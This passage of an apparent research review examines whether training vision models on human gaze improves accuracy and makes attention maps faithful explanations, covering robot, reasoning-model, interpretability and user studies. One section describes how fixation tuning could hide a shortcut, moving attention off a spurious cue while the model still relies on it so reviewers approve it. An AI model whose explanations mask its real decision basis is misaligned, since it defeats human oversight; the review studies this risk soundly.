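| Simulated tasks, predicted gaze | 82.0% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 41.6% |
| Six real-world tasks, recorded gaze | 59.5% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 38.0% |

Raising the weight on gaze matching from 0.001 to 0.01 eliminated the gain, and at 10 the robots did much worse than those trained without gaze. At that weight, training mainly teaches the model to match the gaze map, and much less to make the right movements.

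These numbers don't transfer to other models, because each λ balances a different gaze term against a different task loss. In the video experiments, λ = 100 worked well and λ = 1,000 was only slightly worse, lowering OpenFlamingo's prediction score from .751 to .735. Each new model and task needs its own search for a good λ, and a single poor result may only mean that λ was poorly chosen.

### The cost of imitating every fixation

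Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, found the clearest case of training on gaze hurting performance. Their method trains a vision-language model to write out its reasoning and cite the coordinates of the image point that each step refers to. Gaze influences which points appear in the training examples, but the method doesn't act on the model's attention weights. A model could therefore learn to cite the places people look at while its internal attention stays quite different.

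The human data came from 58 people who answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded pictures while an eye tracker recorded them. Sarch and colleagues used 6,411 of these trials for training. For each one, they gave a large model the picture, the question and the list of fixations, but not the answer, and had it write reasoning that cited points in the picture. They discarded examples with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reproduce the rest word by word, with no separate gaze term in the loss.

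The versions differ in how closely the written reasoning had to follow the fixations:

- "Every fixation" required a reasoning step for each fixation.
- "Selected fixations" allowed the large model to leave some out but not to cite any other points.
- "Gaze as a guide" allowed it to ignore fixations and add points of its own. Sarch and colleagues call the resulting model the Gaze-Guided Reasoner.
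- "Raw gaze" used the recorded coordinates together with what the participants had said aloud while working.
- "No gaze" gave the large model only the picture and the question.

To measure agreement with people, Sarch and colleagues blurred the model's cited points into a map and checked how much probability the map gave to each human fixation:

alignment = average of log₂(q(h) / u)

Here q(h) is the map's probability at fixation *h*, and u is the probability at that point if the map were uniform over the picture. Each bit is a doubling of probability, as in the information gain that Kümmerer and colleagues used, but the baseline is a uniform map instead of a centre map. Comparing one half of the human fixations with the other gives 1.97.

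The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks and alignment in bits per fixation, first after fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and used no gaze data. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of 55.5% and an alignment of 0.46 bits per fixation.

| Training examples | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Alignment, fine-tuned | Accuracy, after reinforcement | Alignment, after reinforcement |
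|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | .71 | 68.8% | .99 |
| Gaze as a guide | 65.3% | .84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Selected fixations | 62.8% | .82 | 67.3% | .99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Raw gaze | 50.2% | .96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between pictures | 55.8% | .01 | – | – |

After fine-tuning, the model that imitated every fixation agreed best with people but was 8.3 points less accurate than the model trained without gaze, and barely more accurate than the untrained model. Accuracy fell most on counting, from 67.7% to 53.1%. The model often rechecked things and got stuck in loops. A person may look at the same object several times because it's easier than remembering it, but a model that has to write something about each look repeats itself a lot.

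This loss must come from having to write about a long list of given points, relevant or not, rather than from following human gaze in particular. In the shuffled version, which used fixations from other pictures, alignment dropped to almost zero but accuracy stayed the same.

Some of the 8.3-point loss may also come from how the large model wrote the examples. For "every fixation" it worked in three stages, first describing each fixated region and then judging its relevance, but for "no gaze" it wrote the reasoning directly. "Selected fixations" used the same three stages as "every fixation" and scored 6.9 points higher, so most of the loss seems to come from the strict rule. With two other base models, gaze as a guide also did best, followed by selected fixations and then every fixation.

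Using gaze as a guide helped much less than strict imitation hurt. Fine-tuning with this guide raised accuracy by 1.1 points over fine-tuning without gaze. Most of this gain came from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. The reported error margins cover repeated tests of the same trained model, so retraining could change a difference this small. Giving the large model shuffled fixations as a guide lowered accuracy only to 63.4%, probably because it was instructed to rely on the picture when the fixations didn't fit.

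After reinforcement learning, the two models had the same accuracy, but the gaze-guided one still agreed more closely with people (1.15 bits versus 0.99). In a sample of its claims, the picture supported the claim and the cited point was on or near the right object 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the model without gaze guidance. A language model made these judgments, and it agreed with each of two human raters about 85% of the time.

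Reinforcement learning also raised the alignment of the model trained without gaze from .71 to .99 bits, an increase about twice the .13 that gaze guidance had added during fine-tuning. Learning to answer correctly can therefore make a model cite more of the places people look at, even without human gaze data. The effect varies, though, and a model that went straight to reinforcement learning with cited points reached an alignment of only .60, with 66.7% accuracy.

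### What separates the gains from the losses

In tests of how strictly a model should follow human gaze, strict imitation usually did worse. The robot experiments varied the weight of the gaze term, while Sarch and colleagues varied how many fixations the written reasoning had to include. The driving results on real roads are an exception. A heavy weight of 0.8 worked best there, though with very few test frames.

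The source of the gaze also matters, at least for robots. Recorded gaze did better than predicted gaze, which did better than a centre map. Knights's shuffled control tested something similar, but for its effect on agreement with people, not on accuracy.

Gaze from people doing a task seems likely to work better than gaze from free viewing, since free viewers have no reason to look at what the task requires. But none of these studies tested this by training the same model on both kinds of gaze. In one GazeAct experiment on simulated tasks, people only watched demonstrations while an eye tracker recorded them, and training on their gaze still raised the model's success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. So the person being recorded may not need to perform the task, though these viewers did know what the robot was trying to do.

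The role of expertise is also untested. The robot operators and drivers were doing the tasks themselves, but nobody compared skilled and unskilled people on the same pictures. Medical imaging would be the natural place to do this, since an untrained person doesn't know what a tumour looks like. The gaze masks for X-rays and mammograms relied on radiologists, with no laypeople for comparison. Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning, the chest X-ray method, uses regions that experts marked rather than recordings of where they looked.

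Gaze might help most when there is little other training data, because it shows the model where to look before it has seen enough examples to learn this. In the driving results, the gain was larger with 472 training frames than with 4,000, which fits this idea, but the two datasets also differ in almost every other way. The gaze-guided reasoner lost its accuracy advantage after reinforcement learning on a pool of about 117,000 further examples, which also fits. In the simulated robot tasks, however, the advantage grew from 4.5 points after 10,000 training steps to 8.8 after 30,000. This doesn't refute the idea, because more steps aren't the same as more data, but it shows that gaze can do more than speed up early learning. GazeAct has 300 demonstrations for each task, so the idea could be tested by training the same model on 30, 100 and 300 of them, with and without gaze, to see whether the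 gain shrinks as the data grows.

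## Does a human-like attention map explain the model's decision better?

Nobody has shown that a more human-like attention map explains the model's decision better. Fixation tuning made ViT-B/16's rollout map somewhat more like human gaze, but Knights didn't test whether the new map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines the model's answers. Tests on other models show that a map can closely match human attention or object outlines without being faithful. In a direct comparison on ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the least faithful of four methods.

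### What a familiar pattern offers

Knights argues that tuning makes the ViT more interpretable because people can understand its maps through "the same psychological constructs that explain human gaze". Psychologists know a lot about where people look, so if a model's maps follow the same patterns, a reviewer can summarize thousands of them in a phrase like "prefers animals" and guess where the next map will be bright. If the reviewer expects the map to highlight a dog and it highlights a fence instead, they have a reason to investigate.

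A human-like attention map would be useful because it is easier to understand. But it can explain why the model answered "dog" only if it also reflects what produced that answer, and its resemblance to human attention is no evidence that it does.

The constructs also explain less in a model than in a person. Knights describes the human preference for living things as an evolved priority, which offers a reason why someone looks at the dog. The tuned ViT's map is brighter on the dog because training rewarded brightness there, so "animacy preference" describes the model's pattern without giving its cause.

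Knights also writes that measuring cognitive biases addresses common concerns about saliency maps, citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues. They were concerned that a map can look sensible without depending on what the model has learned. Bias scores can't rule this out, because they are calculated from the map alone.

### Moving attention without moving the output

Suppose two patches of sky both have the value vector (2, 1). With attention weights of .9 and .1, the mixture that self-attention produces is

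.9 × (2, 1) + .1 × (2, 1) = (2, 1)

Suppose two image patches have the same value vector, (2, 1). Attention weights of .9 and .1 give an output of (2, 1), and so do weights of .1 and .9. Swapping the weights flips the attention map, but the rest of the model receives the same numbers.

Different attention weights can give the same output even when the patches have different values. If three patches have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (.5, 0, .5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 1. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when there are more tokens than numbers in a head's value vector. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and 64 numbers per value vector, so by the paper's formula, each row of weights can shift in at least 133 independent directions without changing the head's output, or 132 if the row must still sum to one.

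Many of those shifts in attention may be impossible in practice. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only the alternative attention weights that a head can compute from its queries and keys. A trained model also uses the same matrices for every photograph, so a shift that leaves the output unchanged for one may change it for another. The algebra shows that attention can shift without changing the output, but it doesn't show that tuning caused such a shift.

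Knights trained the matrices that produce the value vectors, so fixation tuning can also change those vectors and make a patch's attention weight differ from its influence on the output. In the next table, each patch's value is a single number, and the output is the sum of the two patches' contributions.

| Model | Weights | Values | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .8, .2 | 1, 4 | .8, .8 | 1.6 |
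| Tuned, same route | .2, .8 | 4, 1 | .8, .8 | 1.6 |
| Tuned, new route | .2, .8 | 1, 1.75 | .2, 1.4 | 1.6 |

Both tuned models have the same attention map, and all three models give the same output. But only the new-route model relies more on patch 2 than the original does. A real layer can't set each patch's value separately, because all patches share one value matrix, but it can amplify features that only some patches have.

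Knights's loss changes the rollout map while keeping the class token's final vector fixed, and both tuned models in the table would satisfy it. The real tuned ViT may reach the same answers by a new route that depends more on the places people look. Or the route may be the same, and only the rollout map, which ignores value vectors and feed-forward sublayers, may have changed. The published results are rollout maps and accuracies, which are consistent with both explanations. Cancelling patch 2's contribution would distinguish them, because the output would fall to .8 in the same-route model and to .2 in the new-route model.

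The tuned map could even have become more faithful without any change in how the model makes its decisions. Classifiers often rely on the object, and people tend to look at objects, so moving the map toward human fixations might bring it closer to the image regions the model was already using.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate began with text models, as Wiegreffe and Pinter recount in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer and found that the attention weights correlated only weakly with measures of word importance based on gradients and on leaving out each word in turn. For individual texts, they also often found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They concluded that attention weights don't faithfully explain a prediction.

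Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention:

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ is the model's predictions and α its attention weights, with a marking the new model and b the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. This loss closely resembles Knights's, since both preserve the output while changing the attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter moved the attention away from the original, whereas Knights moved it toward human maps.

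After training, the new model had an F1 score of .906 on film reviews, compared with .902 for the original. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights averaged .405, where the maximum is about .69. So a model's attention can change a lot while its answers stay the same, at least with one attention layer and two classes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones. They used each set as fixed attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives that network's F1 scores on two sets of hospital notes and two sets of film reviews.

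| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| Original model | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

On both sets of film reviews, the new weights were worse guides than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training carry information about which words matter, but they warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

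A human-like attention map from a fixation-tuned ViT would probably help guide a simpler classifier, because it highlights objects. But the ViT might still be relying on the background, so this test wouldn't show whether the map explains the ViT's decision.

Other work on text suggests that attention weights explain a decision better when each is multiplied by its gradient. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. Ranking words by this product gave a better order than ranking them by the weight alone. Chefer and colleagues' relevance maps for ViTs combine weights and gradients in the same way.

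Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object to treating plausibility and faithfulness as one property. They give the example of a system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will tend to sound convincing, but nothing in the training ties them to how the system reached its answer. A rollout map trained on fixation maps has much the same problem.

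Researchers still sometimes judge maps by plausibility alone. Stefani and colleagues, for instance, define a relevance map as the contribution of each location to the class score, then use human gaze as the ground truth. By that standard, a map that correctly showed that a model relied on the background would score low.

### Deletion, insertion and randomisation

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing the picture and recording how the output responds. In a deletion test, they remove the regions that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and plot the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked regions first, so a large area is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests ViT-B/16, subtracts the deletion area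 from the insertion area to get a single score.

The deletion and insertion tests can each miss regions that a model uses. If a model can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail, deleting the face changes the prediction little, so the deletion test undervalues a map that correctly highlights the face. The insertion test would credit that map, because the face alone is enough to restore the prediction. But insertion may miss other regions that the model also uses, since the probability can't rise much further once it is near 1.

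The results of both tests also depend on what replaces the missing regions. The model may treat a black square as an object, and a picture full of holes is unlike the images it was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked explanation methods for a ViT with nine fillings, using 6,000 explanations. The deletion rankings varied too much with the filling to be reliable, but the insertion rankings were somewhat more stable.

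Insertion area depends partly on a model's confidence, which complicates comparing an original model with a tuned one. Suppose the original gives the correct class a probability of .9 on the intact picture and has an insertion area of .45, while the tuned model has .6 and .36. The original's area is larger, but divided by its confidence on the intact picture it is .5, compared with .6 for the tuned model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found a similar conflict in ViTs pruned of many of their weights. Training them by distillation increased the insertion area relative to a random map, but the area divided by confidence was lower than in the unpruned model.

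In the same paper, the advantage over a random map was .20 for the original unpruned model and .32 for a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning can apparently make maps score better even without human data, so tests of a fixation-tuned ViT need a control with similar training.

In a randomisation check, the researcher keeps the picture the same but replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, usually starting at the output layer and working backwards, and recomputes the map each time. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what those layers had learned.

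Rollout always fails the first steps of this check because it uses only the attention matrices. Randomizing the classifier's weights makes the predictions meaningless, but the attention matrices in all twelve layers stay the same, and so does the rollout map. Randomizing the last layer's value matrices or feed-forward sublayer doesn't change the map either. Human-like tuning doesn't fix this, because rollout is still computed the same way.

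Passing the randomisation check proves little, however, because even a map of random noise would change with the model's weights if it were generated from them. Randomisation can show that a map doesn't depend on the model, but testing whether the map ranks the right regions highest requires a method such as deletion or insertion.

### Rollout against gradient-based maps

In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) removed the 196 patches of each picture from ViT-B/16's input one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse. Their faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, so a random order would score about 0. They compared rollout with three methods that use information about the chosen class: LRP, which traces relevance back through the network; AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients; and their own BiCAM, which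 also keeps negative contributions.

| Test pictures | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | .269 | .340 | .369 | .382 |
| VOC, several kinds of object | .148 | .403 | .427 | .463 |
| COCO, several kinds of object | .181 | .398 | .414 | .441 |

Rollout scores well above 0, so it contains some information about what matters to the model. But it comes last on all three sets, and it falls furthest behind on pictures with several kinds of object. That makes sense, because rollout gives the same map for every class. The COCO result matters most for Knights's experiment, which used COCO photographs.

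The same experiment shows that a closer match with the object doesn't make a map more faithful. On ImageNet, rollout overlapped better with the marked object than LRP (.36 versus .20 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet LRP was more faithful. LRP's overlap was low because it highlighted only a small part of each object, but 91% of what it highlighted was on the object. A person who expected the map to cover the whole object would probably prefer rollout.

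Su and Luo faced a similar choice when they set up BiCAM. Although they measured faithfulness, they gave up some of it for better-looking maps. They picked the settings whose maps best matched object outlines on VOC, with a faithfulness of .463. Two alternatives they tested scored .475 and .490 but matched the outlines less well.

Rollout did better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, where a small ViT with rollout had less than half the deletion area of either CNN family and the largest insertion area. But the models differed as well as the maps. A ViT whose confidence falls faster when any pixels are removed would have a lower deletion area with any map.

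*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compares attention rollout and Grad-CAM maps for a model that outlines foot ulcers. Faithfulness, measured as insertion score minus deletion score (higher is better), was −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM over 200 images (p = 0.038). As before, the map that matched the wound better (Grad-CAM, on two of three measures) was less faithful. If both tests replaced the hidden parts of the image in the same way, a random order would average 0, which would mean that neither map did well.

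Some recent comparisons omit rollout. *DAVE* (2026), for example, compares its new method with six others on two ViTs, and all six make a map for a chosen class. For ViTs, the old dispute is now largely about measurements, and attention weights on their own have done poorly. None of these experiments used a fixation-tuned model, though, so they can't show whether tuning makes rollout better or worse.

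### Making the explanation human-like instead of the model

A researcher can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the method that draws the map. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with HAG-XAI, a method that combines a CNN's feature maps and gradients using eight learned numbers. Four weight the positive and negative parts of the feature maps and gradients, and four set the width and strength of two blurs. Training adjusts these numbers until the maps resemble human attention. The model's predictions can't change, so any change in faithfulness comes from the map.

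Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested how well human attention maps explained two CNNs, ResNet-50 and Xception, on 144 ImageNet pictures. Some of the human maps came from people naming the object, and others from people explaining why the picture belonged to its class. Both kinds were less faithful to the models than Grad-CAM, though the explainers' maps were more faithful than the namers'. This suggests that a human-like map is not automatically a good explanation of a classifier.

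As one would expect from this, HAG-XAI's maps correlated more strongly with human attention for both classifiers, at over .7 for the explainers' maps, but were slightly less faithful on most measures. Xception's insertion score was the only faithfulness score that improved.

The result was different for object detectors. Liu and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched driving scenes for vehicles, and on insertion tests the human maps were usually more faithful to the detectors than existing gradient maps were. HAG-XAI then improved both plausibility and faithfulness, except on the deletion test for one detector, Faster-RCNN. Liu and colleagues distrust that test because Faster-RCNN's original maps are fragmented, and deleting scattered patches can damage an image wherever the patches are.

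Most of the improvement in the detectors' maps came from blurring them:

| Method | Yolo-v5s, match with people | Yolo-v5s, insertion | Faster-RCNN, match with people | Faster-RCNN, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the learned steps | .355 | .010 | .535 | .056 |
| Blur only | .668 | .081 | .640 | .132 |
| Full HAG-XAI | .691 | .084 | .720 | .129 |

For Yolo-v5s, blurring accounts for more than 90% of the gain in both human-likeness and faithfulness. For Faster-RCNN, the remaining steps made the maps noticeably more human-like but no more faithful. The width of the blur was chosen using human data, but choosing it by insertion score might have worked just as well.

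Across individual images, a map's similarity to human attention was also only weakly related to how well it explained the model's decision, so it is little help in judging whether to trust a particular map. For the detectors' gradient maps, this similarity had a correlation of .09 or .18 with the insertion score, depending on the detector, and almost none with the deletion score.

### Could tuning hide a shortcut?

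The pneumonia detector discussed earlier recognised a hospital's metal token in the corner of its X-rays. An attention map that highlighted the token would alert a reviewer. But tuning the detector on radiologists' fixations, with a loss like Knights's, could reduce the token's attention weight from .4 to .04 while making its value vector ten times as large. The token would then contribute as much to the diagnosis as before, but the map would highlight the lungs and the reviewer would approve the model.

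The distillation loss makes this more likely, because it also preserves the original model's mistakes. Nobody has shown that this happened in Knights's model, and ImageNet shortcuts are usually subtler than a metal token. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment shows that a similar loss can redirect attention while preserving predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when explanations have legal consequences. In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the model was right.

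Human guidance can stop a model from relying on a shortcut if the training acts on a map computed from the output's gradients. Fel describes this as training a model to be right for the right reasons. The best evidence is that relevance-map tuning improved performance on photographs where ordinary shortcuts fail.

Even a gradient-based loss can miss a shortcut, because a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Suppose the score is the smaller of 1 and 5t, where t is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it isn't. With the token present, a slight change in t leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero. But removing the token lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the model could satisfy the loss while still depending on the token. Better accuracy on new kinds of images is more convincing evidence than a better gradient map, because it doesn't depend on any map.

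### An experiment that would decide it

A test of a fixation-tuned ViT should begin by measuring the importance of each patch without any attention map. For the original model, several tuned models and several shuffled controls, the researcher would remove one patch at a time from each test photograph and record the change in the class score. For 5,000 photographs, this takes about a million runs per model, or roughly 20 passes through the ImageNet validation set. Removing larger blocks as well would help to catch evidence that appears in more than one patch. A ViT can also process a shorter list of patches, so the experiment could compare filling the gap in several ways with leaving the patch out.

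If these measured importance maps shifted toward human fixations after tuning, and by more than in the controls, then tuning would have changed which parts of the image the model uses to make its decision. If only the rollout maps shifted, the model would still be using the same parts as before.

The next step is to test whether the tuned rollout map ranks regions correctly. The researcher would run deletion and insertion tests on both the original and the tuned model, ranking patches by each model's rollout map, a gradient-based map, the human fixation map, a centre map and a random map. The researcher should report the results with and without dividing by confidence. If the tuned map is faithful, it should beat the original's map when both are tested on the tuned model. If the route has changed, the tuned map should also fit the tuned model better than it fits the original.

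| Measured importance | Faithfulness of rollout | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward human maps | Rose | The model took a new route, and its map explains it better |
| Moved toward human maps | Same or lower | The route changed, but the map doesn't explain it any better |
| Unchanged | Rose | The map explains the old route better |
| Unchanged | Same or lower | The map looks more human and explains nothing more |

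A planted shortcut would test whether a human-like attention map can mislead reviewers. Before fixation tuning, the researcher would train a ViT on pictures with a coloured corner square that usually indicates the class, then swap the squares between test pictures to measure how often the model's prediction follows the square instead of the object. After tuning, the researcher would repeat the swap and check how much rollout weight the square still gets.

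One version of the experiment should include squares in the tuning pictures, and the other should leave them out. Without squares, the distillation loss does not preserve the model's response to them, so the shortcut might fade by accident. If squares are included and the corner of the map goes dark, but the swap still changes as many answers as before, tuning has hidden the shortcut. The same test with a relevance-map loss would show whether that method removes the shortcut or hides it too.

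## Do people understand the model better when its maps look human?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand a vision transformer better when its maps look human. User studies of other image models show that maps can help people predict what a model will do, but only in some tasks. People also tend to find maps from human-aligned models more reasonable, though this doesn't mean they understand the model better. Maps from a gaze-trained ViT didn't make trainee eye doctors measurably faster or more accurate while the trainees had access to them.

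### Predicting the model's next answer

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its answer for a picture they haven't seen. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test this and analysed the 723 who passed their screening. Each participant studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times. Some saw a map with each study picture. Nobody saw maps during the test, so a map could only help by teaching them something general about the model.

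In each task, participants chose between two classes. The first task used a convolutional network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second used a network that sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who knew the animals but not the model would score 50%.

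The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Bottom-up saliency | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |

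Maps helped with the first two tasks, though the best method differed, and none of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

The last row is the closest to a test of a human-looking map that has nothing to do with the model. It uses bottom-up saliency, which estimates where contrasts in the picture draw the eye, without using the classifier. This is a crude imitation of gaze, and it didn't help. Compared with showing no map, scores fell on two tasks and rose slightly on the third, and Colin and colleagues report no significant difference. Their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none therefore goes too far.

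Grad-CAM's large gain on huskies and wolves came from a model that relied on the background. The maps were useful because they highlighted areas a person wouldn't look at to identify the animal. Tuning the model to attend as people do could have hidden that reliance.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape, size or colour. Fixation tuning wouldn't solve this, since it only changes where the map is bright.

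Maps with better deletion scores weren't more useful either, so a tuned map that passed the faithfulness tests would still need testing on users. Fel responded to these disappointing results by training models to use more human-like strategies, as the neural harmonizer does, and by developing explanations of what a model sees. A natural next step would be to repeat the prediction task with a harmonized ViT.

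### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A map could also help people decide whether to accept a particular answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. The studies covered two methods that draw heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two that match parts of a picture to examples from the training set. Most of the studies hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

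In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions, each with its own map, and picked the correct one. Some also picked the one they thought the model had chosen. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM in percent. Guessing would score 25 on the last two rows.

| Participants' response | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
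|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class from four | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the model's answer from four | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

If half of the bird predictions had been right, participants would have judged 52.6% of them correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When the model was wrong about a bird, participants could often tell which answer it had chosen but not which answer was correct.

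Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Do maps cause the misplaced trust?

Kim and colleagues describe participants' belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias, but their experiment can't show that the maps caused that belief. They had no group without explanations, because those participants would have had nothing to judge. People might believe most of what a computer tells them, whether or not they see a map.

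In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages with help from a model, and one group saw only the model's prediction. The study measured trust by how close participants' guesses were to the model's predictions. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust, even when the prediction was inaccurate. But the uncertainty was large. Compared with no map, good maps could have brought guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the model's, and random maps could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away. Participants rated random maps 4.71 out of 7, not far below the 5.37 they gave to good ones.

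Recent studies of AI explanations in general give some reason to worry. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to predictions raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong. A heat map is less explicit than a written argument, so it may persuade people less.

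### Maps from aligned and unaligned models

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, come closest to changing only the map. Their method, HINT, trains a model to have its largest gradients in the image regions people consider important. They applied it to a captioning model, using COCO's object outlines as the human data, then showed 42 online workers the model's maps from before and after this training.

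Workers compared maps from the HINT-trained model and the original and judged which model was more reasonable, but they didn't have to predict anything about either one. Both maps explained the same word in the same correct caption, whether or not either model would have written it, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison. Workers found the HINT-trained model more reasonable in 49.9% of 1,000 judgments and the original in 33.1%. But HINT training had moved the model's maps toward the named objects, so a worker who saw the word "fork" had an obvious reason to prefer the map that highlighted the fork.

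In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a question-answering model's attention directly on human maps. The attention became more human-like, but the model did not make better use of the picture. On a test that penalises guessing from the wording of the question, its accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 39.5% before. Training the gradients instead raised accuracy to 46.7%.

In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) measured people's decisions instead of their preferences. Participants judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, first without help and then with a model's decision, its map or both. The help came from either ordinary convolutional networks or networks trained to focus on regions that people had marked. About 210 people saw each combination.

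People did better with the human-guided networks. However, seeing the models' decisions improved participants' accuracy, while seeing the maps alone did not. Human guidance had also helped such networks generalise to new kinds of images, so participants may have benefited from better decisions rather than more human-like maps. Each "map" was also a ten-second animation that blended maps from ten networks, so it is hard to say what participants learned from any one network's map.

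### Co-Annotator and trainee eye doctors

Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Annotator*, trained a ViT on the gaze of eight retina specialists and tested its maps with doctors. The model looks for wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. Li and colleagues turned the specialists' fixations on 138 scans into density maps on the ViT's 32 by 32 patch grid, then trained the model with the loss

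L = BCE(ŷ, y) + α · CrossEntropy(Â, A*)

The first term compares the model's diagnosis ŷ with the correct one y. The second is the cross-entropy between the model's attention rollout map Â and the specialists' map A*. Because A* is fixed, this cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so both pull attention toward the human map in the same way. Li and colleagues, unlike Knights, trained on correct diagnoses and didn't try to preserve an earlier model's output. The best setting, α = 0.05, gave 88.4% accuracy on single scans, higher than the same ViT reached without gaze training.

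Ten ophthalmology residents, doctors training as eye specialists, then read three blocks of 15 eyes. They could turn the ViT's map on and off only in the middle block.

| | Before | With the map | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 92.7% | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Time per eye | 20.0 s | 18.9 s | 14.4 s |
| Correct diagnoses per minute | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Divergence between residents' gaze and the map | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.28 |

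Li and colleagues conclude that the map preserved accuracy, but they designed the study to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it can't rule out a loss of four points.

The residents got faster after the map was removed. Li and colleagues suggest that the residents had learned where to look, but acknowledge that practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone did the blocks in the same order. The eye-tracking results favour practice, because the residents' gaze moved significantly further from the map during the guided block and stayed further away afterwards. If they had learned to look where the map pointed, their gaze should have moved closer to it.

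In a second experiment, eight residents received the map along with an editable draft of the findings written by a vision-language model. Correct diagnoses per minute rose from 3.40 to 4.76. This gain probably came mostly from the draft, because residents spent 4.8 seconds less per eye editing their comments but took slightly longer to reach a diagnosis, for a net saving of 3.9 seconds per eye.

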